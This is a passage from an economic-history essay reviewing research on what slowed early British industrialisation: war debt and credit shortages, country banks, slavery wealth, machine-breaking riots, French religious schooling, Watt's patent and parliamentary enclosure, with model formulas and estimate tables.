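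Landowners receive a share $\lambda$ of output, owners of capital receive a share $\alpha$, and workers receive the rest. Ventura and Voth set $\lambda$ at 0.2 and $\alpha$ at 0.4. They set the efficiency of the new technology, $\pi$, at 3, so £1 invested in a mill creates as much productive capital as £3 invested in an estate.

If entrepreneurs can borrow freely, nobles lend them all their savings and everybody's money goes into the new technology. The capital stock then settles at:

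$$k_{\text{credit}} = \left[\frac{\pi\beta(\lambda+\alpha)(1-x)}{\delta}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here $x$ is the share of output that the government spends on war and $\delta$ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If nobody lends to entrepreneurs, $\lambda$ drops out of the equation, because landowners' rents never reach the new technology:

$$k_{\text{no credit}} = \left[\frac{\pi\beta\alpha(1-x)}{\delta}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

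Dividing one by the other cancels everything except the two income shares:

$$\frac{k_{\text{no credit}}}{k_{\text{credit}}} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\lambda+\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} = \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{1.67} \approx 0.51$$

The economy without credit ends up with about half as much capital as the one with a credit market. The gap in income is smaller, because income also depends on land and labour. Income eventually reaches about 1.6 times its pre-industrial level without credit, compared with 2.1 times with it.

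The share of capital that entrepreneurs own in the long run, when nobody lends to them, is:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha(\pi-1)} = 1 - \frac{0.2}{0.4 \times 2} = 0.75$$

An example shows where the 75 percent comes from. Suppose the economy produces £100 after war taxes, of which land earns £20, capital earns £40 and workers earn £40. Entrepreneurs own 75 percent of the capital, so they receive £30 of the profits. Nobles receive the other £10 plus the £20 in rent, which also comes to £30. Suppose, for simplicity, that both groups save all of their income. The entrepreneurs' £30 creates £90 worth of capital and the nobles' £30 creates £30 worth. New capital is therefore split 75 to 25, the same as existing capital, so the shares stop changing. Nobles keep a share of the capital because they continue to receive rent.

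Entrepreneurs get that far only if $\pi$ is greater than $1 + \lambda/\alpha$, which is 1.5 with these values. At the start, nobles own almost all the capital and have £60 to save for every £40 of profit, because they also collect rent. An entrepreneur with £40 of profit has only that £40 to save, and must turn it into £60 worth of capital, 1.5 times as much, to keep up. With a technology that was only 40 percent better, entrepreneurs would lose ground every year, and the new industry would shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy. In a country without lenders, a better technology may fail to spread just because its owners are poor.

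Even a much better technology spreads slowly in the model. Savings in the old economy just replace the 4 percent of capital that wears out each year. With $\pi$ at 3, entrepreneurs invest 8 percent of their capital each year, so it grows 4 percent a year after wear and doubles about every 18 years. Ventura and Voth assume that entrepreneurs start with 0.1 percent of the country's capital. If they started with 1 percent, the takeover would come almost 60 years earlier. The model can therefore explain why a shortage of finance causes a lag, but its estimate of the lag's length depends heavily on that guess.

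### Adding the debt

Ventura and Voth then let the government in their model borrow from nobles to pay for part of its wars. Entrepreneurs buy no bonds because their own businesses earn higher returns. In the simulations, war spending stays at 13.2 percent of output a year, and only the split between taxes and borrowing changes.

| Yearly deficit (% of output) | Peak debt (% of income) | Change in income after 99 years | Entrepreneurs' share of capital after 114 years | Years to cover half the distance to the final income level |
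|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no fall | 7.5% | 225 |
| 1.2 | 94 | −6.5% | 18% | 196 |
| 2.4 | 228 | almost −15% | 50% | 171 |

The debt makes the country poorer at first, because nobles invest less in their estates and nothing immediately replaces that investment. Later it makes the country richer, because low wages have let entrepreneurs grow faster. The bottom row most closely matches the British record of borrowing.

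The simulated fall in income didn't happen in Britain, where output per worker grew slowly but steadily from 1770. Ventura and Voth acknowledge the mismatch and say that adding a general rise in productivity would remove it. The simulation also starts the inventions and the borrowing in the same year, whereas Britain had been borrowing heavily for more than seventy years when Arkwright patented the water frame. Finally, the model leaves out wartime recruitment, which made farm workers scarce and would have pushed wages up just when the debt was supposed to be pushing them down.

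A more serious problem is that the government in the model never has to raise taxes to pay its debt. This is possible only if nobles were investing so much in their estates that they would have been better off investing less. As evidence, Ventura and Voth calculate that farm capital grew by £138 million between 1770 and 1810, while profits were only £43 million, a fifth of the total farm income of £217 million. But £217 million over forty years is little more than £5 million a year, far too small for the country's largest industry. They seem to have compared forty years of investment with a few years of income. The argument fails if farming earned more than about £17 million a year, as it surely did, because a fifth of that income would exceed the investment.

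The later history of the debt raises the same doubt. Britain owed £792 million in 1815 and £843 million in 1914, so the government must have paid nearly all the interest out of taxes. The debt became a small burden because the economy grew.

In *Prometheus Shackled* (2013), Temin and Voth suggested the opposite, that usury laws and heavy public debt together slowed growth in the early industrial revolution. Both arguments start from a financial system that failed to serve industry, and both allow that government borrowing reduced output at first. They disagree about the long run, which depends on how the displaced money would otherwise have been invested. Losing it hurt manufacturers if some of it would have reached them through banks, but not if it would have gone into draining fields. Ventura and Voth also say that the best outcome would have been a financial system that moved money straight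 from farming to industry, and that war debt helped only because Britain lacked one.

Public debt could also have helped by improving the banks. Temin and Voth noted in 2005 that Hoare's customers may have been willing to leave money on deposit partly because they could move it into safe bonds every few years. In *Crowding in during the Seven Years' War* (2024), Sissoko and Palma found from the minutes of the Bank of England that war borrowing reduced private investment at first but raised it in the long run, as the war and the Bank's response transformed the financial system. This is a more plausible route to growth than the collapse in farm wages, because it does not depend on the government getting its money for free.

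### Banks outside London

Grossman (2013), reviewing *Prometheus Shackled*, objected that Temin and Voth generalised from Hoare's, a bank on Fleet Street, more than 150 miles from where the industrial revolution happened. Hoare's is the only London bank of the period with records complete enough for this work, but it was probably unusual, since it survived for three centuries and had aristocratic customers. Manufacturers in Lancashire or Yorkshire would have gone to a country bank.

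The number of country banks grew from a few dozen in 1750 to about 700 in the 1820s, even though the usury ceiling and the six-partner limit applied to them too. Their founders included merchants, landowners and traders. They issued banknotes, exchanged merchants' bills for cash and lent locally. The economic historian Liam Brunt has described some of them as venture capitalists, investors who back risky new firms in the hope of a large return. Ventura and Voth find the comparison strained, because a bank that could earn no more than 5 percent on a loan had little to gain if the firm succeeded.

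Heblich and Trew tested whether country banks mattered, using data on men's jobs in 10,528 parishes outside London in 1817 and 1881. Simply comparing places with and without banks could mislead, because bankers may have opened banks where they expected industry to grow. They therefore used the postal routes of Elizabeth I's reign. The Crown had laid out six roads from London for official messages, and riders changed horses at towns about 24 kilometres apart. Country bankers later favoured these towns because they needed a safe way to bring gold from London. In 1791, 130 of the 150 towns with a country bank were post towns.

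Parishes that had been Elizabethan post towns had 38 percent more people working in finance in 1817 than similar parishes nearby. Heblich and Trew estimate that one standard deviation more employment in finance raised the annual growth of industrial jobs by 0.93 percentage points. Over 64 years, this compounds to about 80 percent more industrial jobs. The effect had almost disappeared 10 kilometres from the bank.

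The estimate is surprisingly large, because one standard deviation is less than the difference between a parish with nobody working in finance and a parish with a single banker. The result also depends on post towns having had no other lasting advantage, such as better news or busier inns. Heblich and Trew calculate that an advantage worth about 11 percent more industrial jobs over the whole period would make the effect of banks statistically uncertain. They consider an advantage that large implausible, because it would match the benefit of lying on a coalfield. Industry near a bank may also have grown partly at the expense of distant places without one, in which case adding up the local gains would exaggerate the national gain.

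Their data start in 1817, after the wars had ended. *Banking and Innovation* (Wei, 2024) compared nearly six hundred districts between 1750 and 1825 and found that better access to banks led to more patents. The effect was modest, with one standard deviation more access raising patenting by about 16 percent of a standard deviation, and these banks made only short-term loans. Wei's 2023 presentation, also titled *Banking and Innovation*, gave contrary examples of bankers turning down Arkwright and Matthew Boulton, Watt's business partner.

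### Money from slavery

Slaveholding gave some manufacturers another source of capital. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it compensated the slaveholders, and their claims record who they were and how much they owned. Of the fifteen men who founded the firm that built the Great Western Cotton Works in Bristol, eight appear in these records and a ninth was a slaveholder's son.

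Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, tested whether wealth from slavery promoted industry. Places with more slaveholders may already have been richer or better at trade, so they used differences due to chance. Bad weather lengthened some Atlantic crossings, and more of the captive Africans died as drinking water ran out and disease spread. The traders behind those voyages lost money and were less likely to stay in the business. Heblich and colleagues traced the traders to their families' home districts and adjusted for the number from each district, so the comparison depends mainly on the traders' luck at sea.

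Places with more slavery wealth had more cotton mills, more manufacturing jobs and fewer farm jobs by the 1830s. An increase of one standard deviation in slavery wealth went with 0.83 standard deviations more cotton mills in 1838. Using a model of trade and migration between places, Heblich and colleagues estimate that slavery wealth raised national income by 3.5 percent by 1833, or about ten years of growth at the slow pace of the time. They estimate that it raised income by more than 40 percent in the places most involved in slavery.

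The pattern suggests capital was scarce. If manufacturers everywhere could have borrowed cheaply, it would have mattered much less whether their neighbours were rich. But slave traders also had ships, overseas customers and contacts in the cotton trade, which would have helped a mill. Part of the 3.5 percent is income from the plantations, so the gain to British industry was smaller.

Historians have long disagreed about how profitable slavery was. By conventional estimates the slave trade earned about 0.5 percent of GDP, which critics consider too little to have paid for an industrial revolution. The economic historian Barbara Solow put the profits from owning slaves at about 5 percent of GDP, equal to roughly 80 percent of domestic investment. Others think West Indian planters barely covered their costs. These national estimates are therefore less secure than the finding that mills clustered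 where wealth from slavery was concentrated.

### Did early factories need outside money?

The older view among economic historians is that finance was incidental to the industrial revolution. Few firms received outside money before 1850, and many didn't need much, since a workshop could start with a few cheap spinning jennies. Allen estimates that the return on capital in manufacturing rose from over 10 percent to about 25 percent. An owner who earned 20 percent a year and reinvested all of it would double the size of the business in under four years, compared with 18 years in Ventura and Voth's model. At that rate, a shortage of loans could delay a successful firm by a decade or so, but hardly by a century.

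Short-term bank loans could also help pay for machinery indirectly. A mill owner who bought raw cotton on three months' credit could spend the cash this freed on spindles. The records of surviving firms may understate the shortage of finance, though, because people who could not raise enough money to start a mill left no accounts.

High profits are also the best evidence that manufacturers were short of finance. If savers had been able to lend to them freely, they would have kept lending until competition drove profits down towards the return on bonds. Part of the gap between a 5 percent return on bonds and a 20 percent profit compensated owners for risk and their own work, but it is hard to explain the whole gap that way.

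British savers could fund very large projects when they had a suitable way to invest. They met the huge cost of the early railway network in about twenty years, while the usury ceiling was still in force. The ceiling applied only to interest, and railway companies sold shares, which paid dividends. Parliament also authorised each company individually, as it had done for the canals, so the repeal of the Bubble Act may not have been essential for the railways. Cotton mills were smaller, riskier and harder for outsiders to judge, and most of their owners kept paying for new machines out of profits.

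## Did resistance to machines and cultural attitudes slow them down?

Riots probably slowed the spread of threshing machines in southern England after 1830. Little evidence suggests that riots delayed cotton machinery for long, and there seem to be no published estimates of how many years they delayed any British machine. The effect of cultural attitudes is harder to test, and the most careful attempt to measure it covers France after 1870, when Britain had already industrialised.

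### Jennies, stocking frames and power looms

Riots changed where some owners put their machines, but the spinning jenny still spread quickly. In 1768 a crowd of hand spinners near Blackburn broke into Hargreaves's house and smashed his jennies. He moved to Nottingham and continued his work. In 1779, during a slump in trade, crowds in Lancashire destroyed one of Arkwright's mills near Chorley and toured the villages breaking jennies. They mostly spared machines with 24 spindles or fewer, which a woman could use at home, and broke the larger ones that were drawing work into workshops. Robert Peel, a calico printer whose grandson became prime minister, moved to Burton-on-Trent after rioters attacked his works.

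The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. Their first attacks, in Nottinghamshire in 1811, were on an old technology, the hand-powered stocking frame, which dated from 1589. Knitters broke the frames because employers were cutting pay, hiring untrained workers and using wide frames to make cheap, badly sewn stockings. In Yorkshire, workers objected to the machines themselves. Croppers, skilled workers who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked mills in 1812 that used shearing frames to do the same job. That spring, crowds in Lancashire attacked one mill that used power looms and burned down another. The last big attack was in 1816, on John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough, after which Heathcoat moved to Devon.

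In cotton, the power loom is the most likely case of a long delay caused by resistance. In the early 1790s a Manchester mill that had just begun to install Cartwright's looms burned down after its owners received threatening letters, and other manufacturers were slow to try the looms. But the early looms also broke threads and had to stop while a worker brushed paste onto the yarn, so manufacturers who refused to buy them may have feared arson or may simply have thought them poor machines. The Luddites did not hold the loom back for long, if at all, since Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,000 in 1820 and 55,000 in 1829.

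### Captain Swing

Farm labourers did more damage. The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, and by 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials in 45 counties. Farmers received threatening letters from "Captain Swing", another invented leader. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines between August and December 1830.

Andrew Meikle had invented the threshing machine in 1786. Horse-driven versions raised output per worker about fivefold and water-driven ones about tenfold. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. In the University of St.Gallen's *How the first industrial country fought its way to riches* (2026), Caprettini connects the riots to the wars against France. The machines had spread because labour was scarce while men were away fighting, and the soldiers returned to find the threshing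 work gone.

Bad harvests, strained poor relief and the loss of common land also made labourers angry, so the machines might have been only a convenient target. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the machines' effect. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms with a machine or from makers who listed their customers. They added machines recorded in official surveys of farming, and took the riots from a database local historians had built from court records and newspapers. Across the 9,674 parishes in their data, riots broke out in 13.6 percent of those with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent of those with one.

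Each additional machine in a parish was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish. The true effect could be smaller if something else encouraged both machines and riots, or larger if farmers avoided machines where they expected trouble. One Oxfordshire farmer had so many labourers to employ that he had them dig the fields with spades instead of using a plough.

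Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where farmers bought machines but had no other influence on riots. They chose the soil. Early machines paid only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because heavy clay held too much water. Soil type also long predates any quarrel between farmers and labourers. After allowing for differences in population, occupations and location, a parish with nothing but heavy soil had 0.034 fewer machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through the machines, the effect of one machine is:

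$$\frac{-0.218}{-0.034} \approx 6.4 \text{ riots}$$

A second version, which compares parishes within the same region, gives 6.6.

These figures are too large to apply everywhere. At 6.4 riots per machine, the roughly 600 machines recorded in newspapers and surveys would have caused about 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 occurred. The figures are high partly because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had an advertisement that mentioned one. If that share held everywhere, each recorded machine would stand for about nine real ones, and each real machine would have caused about 0.7 riots. The total would still be too high, so the estimate probably describes the big wheat-growing parishes, where a machine put the most men out of work, and exaggerates the effect elsewhere.

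Wheat farming might also have caused unrest without the machines, perhaps because it needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with light and heavy soil had similar populations, occupations and spending on the poor, and no clear difference in unrest before 1830. The evidence on earlier unrest is weak, because their newspaper search found only 610 arson attacks and 69 attacks on machines in the previous 72 years. But their result would hold even if soil had a fairly large direct effect on riots, so the machines very probably played some part. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land.

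### How long did the riots delay the machines?

The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought the Swing rioters were the most effective machine-breakers, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". The only estimate of the effect is in Voth and Caprettini's discussion paper *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, revised 2019), which preceded the published article. They counted threshing and mowing machines in newspaper advertisements between 1832 and 1853 and compared parishes by their distance from the nearest attack on a machine. A parish at the average distance had 42 percent more machines than one where an attack had happened, and a third more inventors in the ten years or so after the riots.

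No equivalent of the soil test supports these comparisons, and the published article omits them. They rely on only about 400 machines in 6,500 parishes. Rioters chose places with many poor and underemployed labourers, where farmers had less reason to buy machines anyway because hand threshing was cheap. The 42 percent may therefore reflect cheap labour as well as fear. Some of the gap may also come from machines that rioters destroyed and farmers never replaced.

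Voth and Caprettini do not convert the gap into years, which would depend on how fast machines were spreading. If the number of machines elsewhere was growing 5 percent a year, a parish that was 42 percent behind was about seven years behind. At 10 percent a year, it was less than four years behind. These growth rates are guesses, so the calculation shows only that a large gap in the number of machines can mean a fairly short lag.

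The national economic loss from the riots must have been small. Threshing took up about half of farm work for five months, or a fifth of the farm year. A machine that raised output per worker fivefold would save four fifths of that, about a sixth of all farm labour. Farming employed roughly a quarter of British workers, so machines on every farm would have freed about 4 percent of the workforce, and the riots delayed part of that gain in part of the country. Many of the workers the machines replaced had no other work in winter.

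### Why the machine-breakers lost

The economic historian Joel Mokyr disputes the idea that firms adopt every profitable technique. *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (Mokyr 1997) treats the decision as partly political. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992), he argues that resistance usually works outside the market and comes from people whose assets a new technique threatens and from intellectuals who oppose new technology on principle.

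A worker's skill is one of those assets. Suppose a shearing frame saves a million customers one shilling a year each, or £50,000 in total, and costs a thousand croppers £30 a year each, or £30,000. The country gains, since customers could compensate the croppers in full and still have £20,000 left. But the croppers will fight harder, because each of them loses £30 and no customer will lobby Parliament over a shilling. A mill owner with a frame can undercut the croppers, so they can win only if Parliament bans the frame, a guild forbids it or a mob breaks it. The outcome therefore depends largely on what the state allows.

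Frey makes a related argument in *The Technology Trap* but puts more emphasis on rulers' motives. For centuries, he argues, governments gained little from machines that replaced workers and feared hungry crowds, so they often sided with the crowds. Britain changed course because merchants and manufacturers had gained political influence and because a country that refused new machines risked losing trade to its rivals. After the riots of 1779, Lancashire's magistrates resolved that the new machines had benefited the county and that banning them in Britain would only drive them abroad.

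Parliament sided with manufacturers against workers most clearly in the woollen trade. A law of 1551 banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the fibres on cloth before shearing, and other Tudor laws required workers to serve apprenticeships. Croppers and weavers petitioned Parliament and went to court to have these laws enforced. Parliament suspended them in 1803 and repealed most of them in 1809, two years before the Luddite attacks began. In 1812 it made breaking a stocking frame punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the Luddite districts, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for murdering a mill owner, attacking a mill or robbing houses.

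In 1830 the state was just as harsh but less united. Some Norfolk magistrates advised farmers to stop using threshing machines, and Lord Melbourne, the new Home Secretary, had to tell magistrates not to give way. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them and transported more than 450 people to Australia. If Hobsbawm was right that the machines were slow to return, harsh punishment wasn't enough to protect them. Barns and haystacks were harder to guard than mills, and farmers had to live among the labourers their machines had replaced.

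French governments had more trouble controlling such crowds. In the summer of 1789, crowds in and around Rouen destroyed hundreds of spinning machines. The historian Jeff Horn argued in *The Path Not Taken* (2006) that fear of popular revolt made French officials and manufacturers more cautious than their British counterparts for decades. French law also favoured owners, since the revolutionary government abolished the guilds and banned workers' associations in 1791, so the difference from Britain would have to lie in enforcement. Allen's explanation, that jennies cost more relative to wages in France, accounts for the slow start even without the riots.

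Mokyr and Frey explain the British pattern well, but nobody has measured how much sooner Britain mechanised because its government sided with the owners. Comparing two countries can't isolate that effect when they also differed in wages, coal and war. Mokyr and Frey's argument fits the early stages of the lag better than the later ones, because the British state had been protecting machines for decades by the time steam had its main effect on productivity.

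### Religion and schooling in France

Attitudes might slow technology even where nobody breaks a machine. Squicciarini (2019), in *Devotion and Development*, tested whether Catholicism did so in nineteenth-century France. About 98 percent of the population was Catholic, so she compared how devout places were. In 1791 the revolutionary government required priests to swear loyalty to its reorganisation of the Church. Parishioners pressed them to accept or refuse, so Squicciarini treated a high rate of refusal as a sign of a devout area. On average 42 percent refused, from 4 percent in the Var, on the Mediterranean coast, to 88 percent in the Morbihan, in Brittany.

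Before 1870 devotion made no visible difference to industrialization. Departments (the administrative districts of France) with more refusals had about as many steam engines per person in the 1840s and about as many industrial workers in 1866. But by 1901 the share of workers in industry was about 9 percentage points lower in a very devout department than in one of the least devout. Squicciarini attributes the change to schooling. Early factories needed few educated workers, but electrical and chemical industries needed people who could read a drawing or use the metric system. French public schools began to teach these skills, while Catholic schools concentrated on religion. A law of 1882 removed religious teaching from public schools, and many Catholic parents then paid for private Catholic schools although the public ones were free. Departments with many Catholic schools had a smaller share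 of workers in industry 10 to 15 years later, when the pupils had started work.

Kelly (2021) replied in *Devotion or Deprivation* that devout regions were simply poor. The north and east of France, where industry grew, had better soil, higher wages and higher literacy long before 1870. When Kelly added a single variable to separate the north and east from the rest, the estimated effect of devotion fell by about three fifths and was no longer clearly different from zero. Adding soil quality and distance from coal reduced it almost to nothing. Other measures of devotion, such as gifts to the Church in about 1830, had no link with later industry. Kelly also found that Catholic schools were common where public schools were scarce, especially for girls, and may have taught children who would otherwise have had no schooling. In Kelly's account, much of the south lost its small workshops because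 new local railways exposed them to competition from northern factories.

Squicciarini had anticipated part of the objection, and still found an effect after comparing departments within the same region and leaving out Brittany. In case devotion had some deeper cause, Squicciarini also used outbreaks of plague during the Reformation, which seem to have weakened loyalty to the Church where they struck. Kelly's controls are still hard to dismiss. They would hide the effect of religion if religion had made the devout regions poor, but Squicciarini's results show no effect before 1870, and Kelly's measures of prosperity mostly date from before then. The claim that Catholic schooling held back French industry now looks doubtful.

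Squicciarini also found no clear link between religious devotion and the number of cotton-spinning, metalworking and paper-making firms in a district before 1870. If Squicciarini is right that schooling mattered only once technology required it, British attitudes to technical education could hardly have caused much of the lag before 1870.

### Landowners, manufacturers and useful knowledge

Historians have also blamed the British upper class for looking down on trade. Martin Wiener argued in *English Culture and the Decline of the Industrial Spirit* (1981) that manufacturers' sons went to public schools, learned to prefer the life of a country gentleman and left the family business. Wiener relied mainly on books, speeches and architecture. These show what educated people admired, but not how many firms lost an heir or how much investment fell. He also dated the change from the middle of the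 nineteenth century, by which time most of steam's long lag was over.

The landed class of the eighteenth century was more involved in industry than its reputation suggests. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and other landowners earned large sums from coal under their estates. Nobles did keep much of their wealth in land, but their readiness to buy government bonds suggests that the lack of a safe way to invest in industry held them back as much as a lack of interest did. Social ambition could also help industry. Arkwright used his profits to buy an estate and build a castle, and the hope of doing the same may have encouraged others to go into business.

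Mokyr takes nearly the opposite view of British culture. In the interview *How Did We Get So Rich*, he traces modern growth to an Enlightenment belief that practical knowledge could improve the world. *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (Mokyr 2017) gives examples. The engineer John Smeaton tested designs by changing one part at a time, and experiments like this helped improve water wheels after centuries of slow progress. Chemists' study of gases led to gas lighting. Progressive manufacturers read science and hired scientists as consultants. The same culture came to condemn special privileges that enriched one group at the expense of others, which would have made it harder for a trade to defend a ban on a rival's machine.

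The argument is weakest in textiles, the leading industry of the period. Mokyr agrees that cotton machines needed almost no science, and cites the historian Donald Cardwell's remark that nothing in them would have puzzled Archimedes. Outside textiles, Cort and Trevithick had little formal training. Other scholars, including McCloskey, doubt that science mattered much to industry before the twentieth century. Mokyr answers that science and tinkering helped each other, so trying to divide the credit between them misses the point. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test.

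Some quantitative support comes from France. Squicciarini also found that departments with more subscribers to Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, a major Enlightenment reference work, generally had more industry around 1900. But people in prosperous places could better afford an expensive encyclopedia, so Kelly's objection applies here too.

The Enlightenment also reached France and the Netherlands, so a belief in useful knowledge can't alone explain why Britain industrialised first. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published his theory of the steam engine in 1824 after watching one at work. The French ignored his book, but British engine builders later took far more interest in it, probably because they had more engines to improve.

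## Which laws and institutions slowed new technology, and which sped it up?

British law on land and roads probably delayed new methods by decades in some places, until Parliament loosened it with thousands of separate acts. There is weaker evidence for the best-known complaint about the law, that Watt's patent held back the steam engine.

### Did Watt's patent delay steam?

A British patent gave an inventor the sole right to an invention for 14 years. Watt received one in January 1769 for the separate condenser, the vessel that let the cylinder stay hot. He had produced very little by 1775, when his new partner, Matthew Boulton, helped him persuade Parliament to extend the patent to 1800. Until then, nobody else could lawfully build an engine with a separate condenser without the partners' permission.

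Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, argue that Watt's patent on the separate condenser delayed the spread and improvement of steam engines. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower patented a two-cylinder compound engine. It saved fuel but needed a separate condenser, so Boulton and Watt took him to court and won in 1799. Engineers did not return to the compound design until 1804. Boldrin and Levine add that Britain gained about 750 steam horsepower a year under Watt's patent and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it expired.

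Those figures are misleading, because steam power was growing from a tiny base. On the horsepower figures that Crafts also used, it grew 5.0 percent a year between 1760 and 1800 and 5.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830. If the earlier rate had simply continued, Britain's steam horsepower in 1830 would have been:

$$35{,}000 \times 7^{30/40} \approx 151{,}000$$

The actual figure was 165,000. Steam might still have grown faster before 1800 without the patent, but the jump from 750 to 4,000 isn't evidence of that. Mine and mill owners could also buy engines that the patent didn't cover. The historians John Kanefsky and John Robey traced 2,191 engines built in the eighteenth century, and Boulton and Watt supplied only 478 of them.

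The critics have a better case on fuel efficiency. Engineers measured it by an engine's duty, the pounds of water it could lift one foot by burning a bushel of coal. In Cornwall, Boulton and Watt charged mines a third of the value of the coal their engine saved compared with an old engine, whose duty they put at 7 million. Pole (1844), in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, noted that this standard ignored John Smeaton's improvements to the old engine, which had raised its duty by 40 or 50 percent.

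If an old engine burned 1,700 bushels of coal a week, a Watt engine with a duty of 17 million, the Cornish average in a 1798 survey according to Grace's Guide, would do the same work with 700. The mine would save 1,000 bushels and pay for 333. But a Smeaton engine with a duty of 10 million would have burned only 1,190 bushels, so the Watt engine saves only 490 more, and the payment takes two thirds of that. The Watt engine is still worth having, but by much less than its fuel consumption suggests.

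Cornish engineers tried to improve on Watt's engine, but Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, report that Boulton and Watt's strict enforcement of the patent frustrated them and that fuel efficiency stagnated. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, dates the rapid improvement to about 1811–46. It began eleven years after the patent expired, when the mines started to publish *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly record of each engine's design and performance. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when any mine burned less coal, while engineers worked as independent consultants and wanted their best results known. After 1812 Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4 percent to 0.9 percent, even though its engines were the best in the country.

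Defenders of Watt's patent offer other reasons for the delay. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, argue that high-pressure engines came late partly because people thought them too dangerous, and that the patent may even have hastened them. An engine that released its steam into the air, like Trevithick's, needed no condenser and so could be built without infringing Watt's patent. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, describes Boulton and Watt as reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license. MacLeod and Nuvolari (2016), in *Inventive Activities, Patents and Early Industrialisation*, find Selgin and Turner's case ingenious but not completely convincing.

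Lancashire's experience suggests that the patent was not the main obstacle. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) found that manufacturers there kept choosing Watt's low-pressure engine although the more efficient Cornish design was widely discussed. Coal was cheap there, and some manufacturers didn't believe the Cornish figures. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and concluded that the Cornish claims broke the laws of nature.

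The patent extension probably brought Watt's engine to market sooner but made it more expensive. Boldrin and Levine think Watt didn't need the extension, since he had already made the invention and the firm had broken even by 1783. But the original patent would have expired in January 1783. When Boulton decided to invest, he could have expected to do little more than recover his money by then, though a firm with a head start might have kept earning afterwards.

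Other parts of the patent system did less to attract inventors. A patent covering England, Scotland and Ireland cost about £350, when a skilled worker earned £1 or £2 a week. Parliament cut the initial fee to £25 in 1852, and the number of patents rose from 455 in 1851 to 2,187 in 1853. Mills of Arkwright's type spread quickly only after a court cancelled one of his patents.

### Dividing up the fields

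In 1750 land in more than a third of English parishes was not private property in the modern sense, according to a Hoover Institution essay. Farmers owned strips scattered across large open fields, but they shared common pasture and the right to graze animals on the fields after the harvest. This shared grazing made it difficult to adopt the Norfolk rotation, which replaced the idle year between grain crops with turnips or clover, because the neighbours' animals would eat the turnips.

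A parish could abolish the open-field system by enclosure, which gave each owner a single block of land. Without an act of Parliament, enclosing a whole parish required every landowner to agree. If each owner independently has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 60 percent with 10 owners and only 13 percent with 40. Parliament began to accept less than unanimity, and by the late eighteenth century it usually required the consent of the owners of about three quarters of the land by value.

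Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, tried to measure how enclosure acts affected farming by using differences in how Parliament handled petitions. A committee, usually of local MPs, checked each bill against a long list of procedural rules, and some committees passed more bills than others. The success rate of petitions from nearby parishes therefore helps to predict whether a parish would get an act, but should have little to do with its soil or its farmers. Comparing enclosed parishes directly with the rest would mislead, because many of the rest had already fenced much of their land and so had less to gain from an act.

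By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent. The estimate applies to parishes for which the committee's attitude made the difference. Across all parishes, Heldring and colleagues put the average effect 75 to 78 percent lower. Earlier estimates also vary widely:

| Estimate | Rise in wheat yields |
|---|---|
| Arthur Young, 1808 | 50% |
| Heldring and colleagues, parishes that depended on the committee | 45% |
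| Michael Turner, 1980s | about 25% |
| Heldring and colleagues, all parishes | about 10% |
| Robert Allen, 1992 | 1.9% |

Land rents support the estimates in the lower half of the table. Heldring and colleagues found that enclosure raised rents by about 25 percent. If wages and prices stay the same and land earns 30 percent of income, productivity rises by 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5 percent. The method behind the higher estimates also implies that enclosure raised the Gini coefficient of land values by 0.22. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when all plots are worth the same, to 1, and its average was already 0.74. An average parish would have ended up close to the maximum, so the higher estimates either describe unusual parishes or are too large.

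Even the large estimate implies that the national wheat yield grew slowly. If acts of Parliament enclosed a third of the wheat land between 1750 and 1830 and raised its yields by 45 percent, the national yield rose by 15 percent, or less than 0.2 percent a year. If they raised yields on that land by 10 percent, the national yield rose by about 3 percent over the whole period. Heldring and colleagues found that parishes with an act used turnips and the new rotation more, had better roads, and produced more farming patents, though some historians think open-field farmers could adopt new crops without enclosure.

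Heldring and colleagues found that people who left enclosed parishes were more likely than other migrants to go to industrial areas, mainly because those areas were close. They were no more likely to work in manufacturing, so the finding only partly supports Karl Marx's argument that enclosure drove the rural poor into the factories. Enclosure cost at least £12 an acre, which probably forced some small owners to sell. An owner of 20 acres might have had to find £240, almost five times the farm's yearly income.

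### Estates that nobody could change

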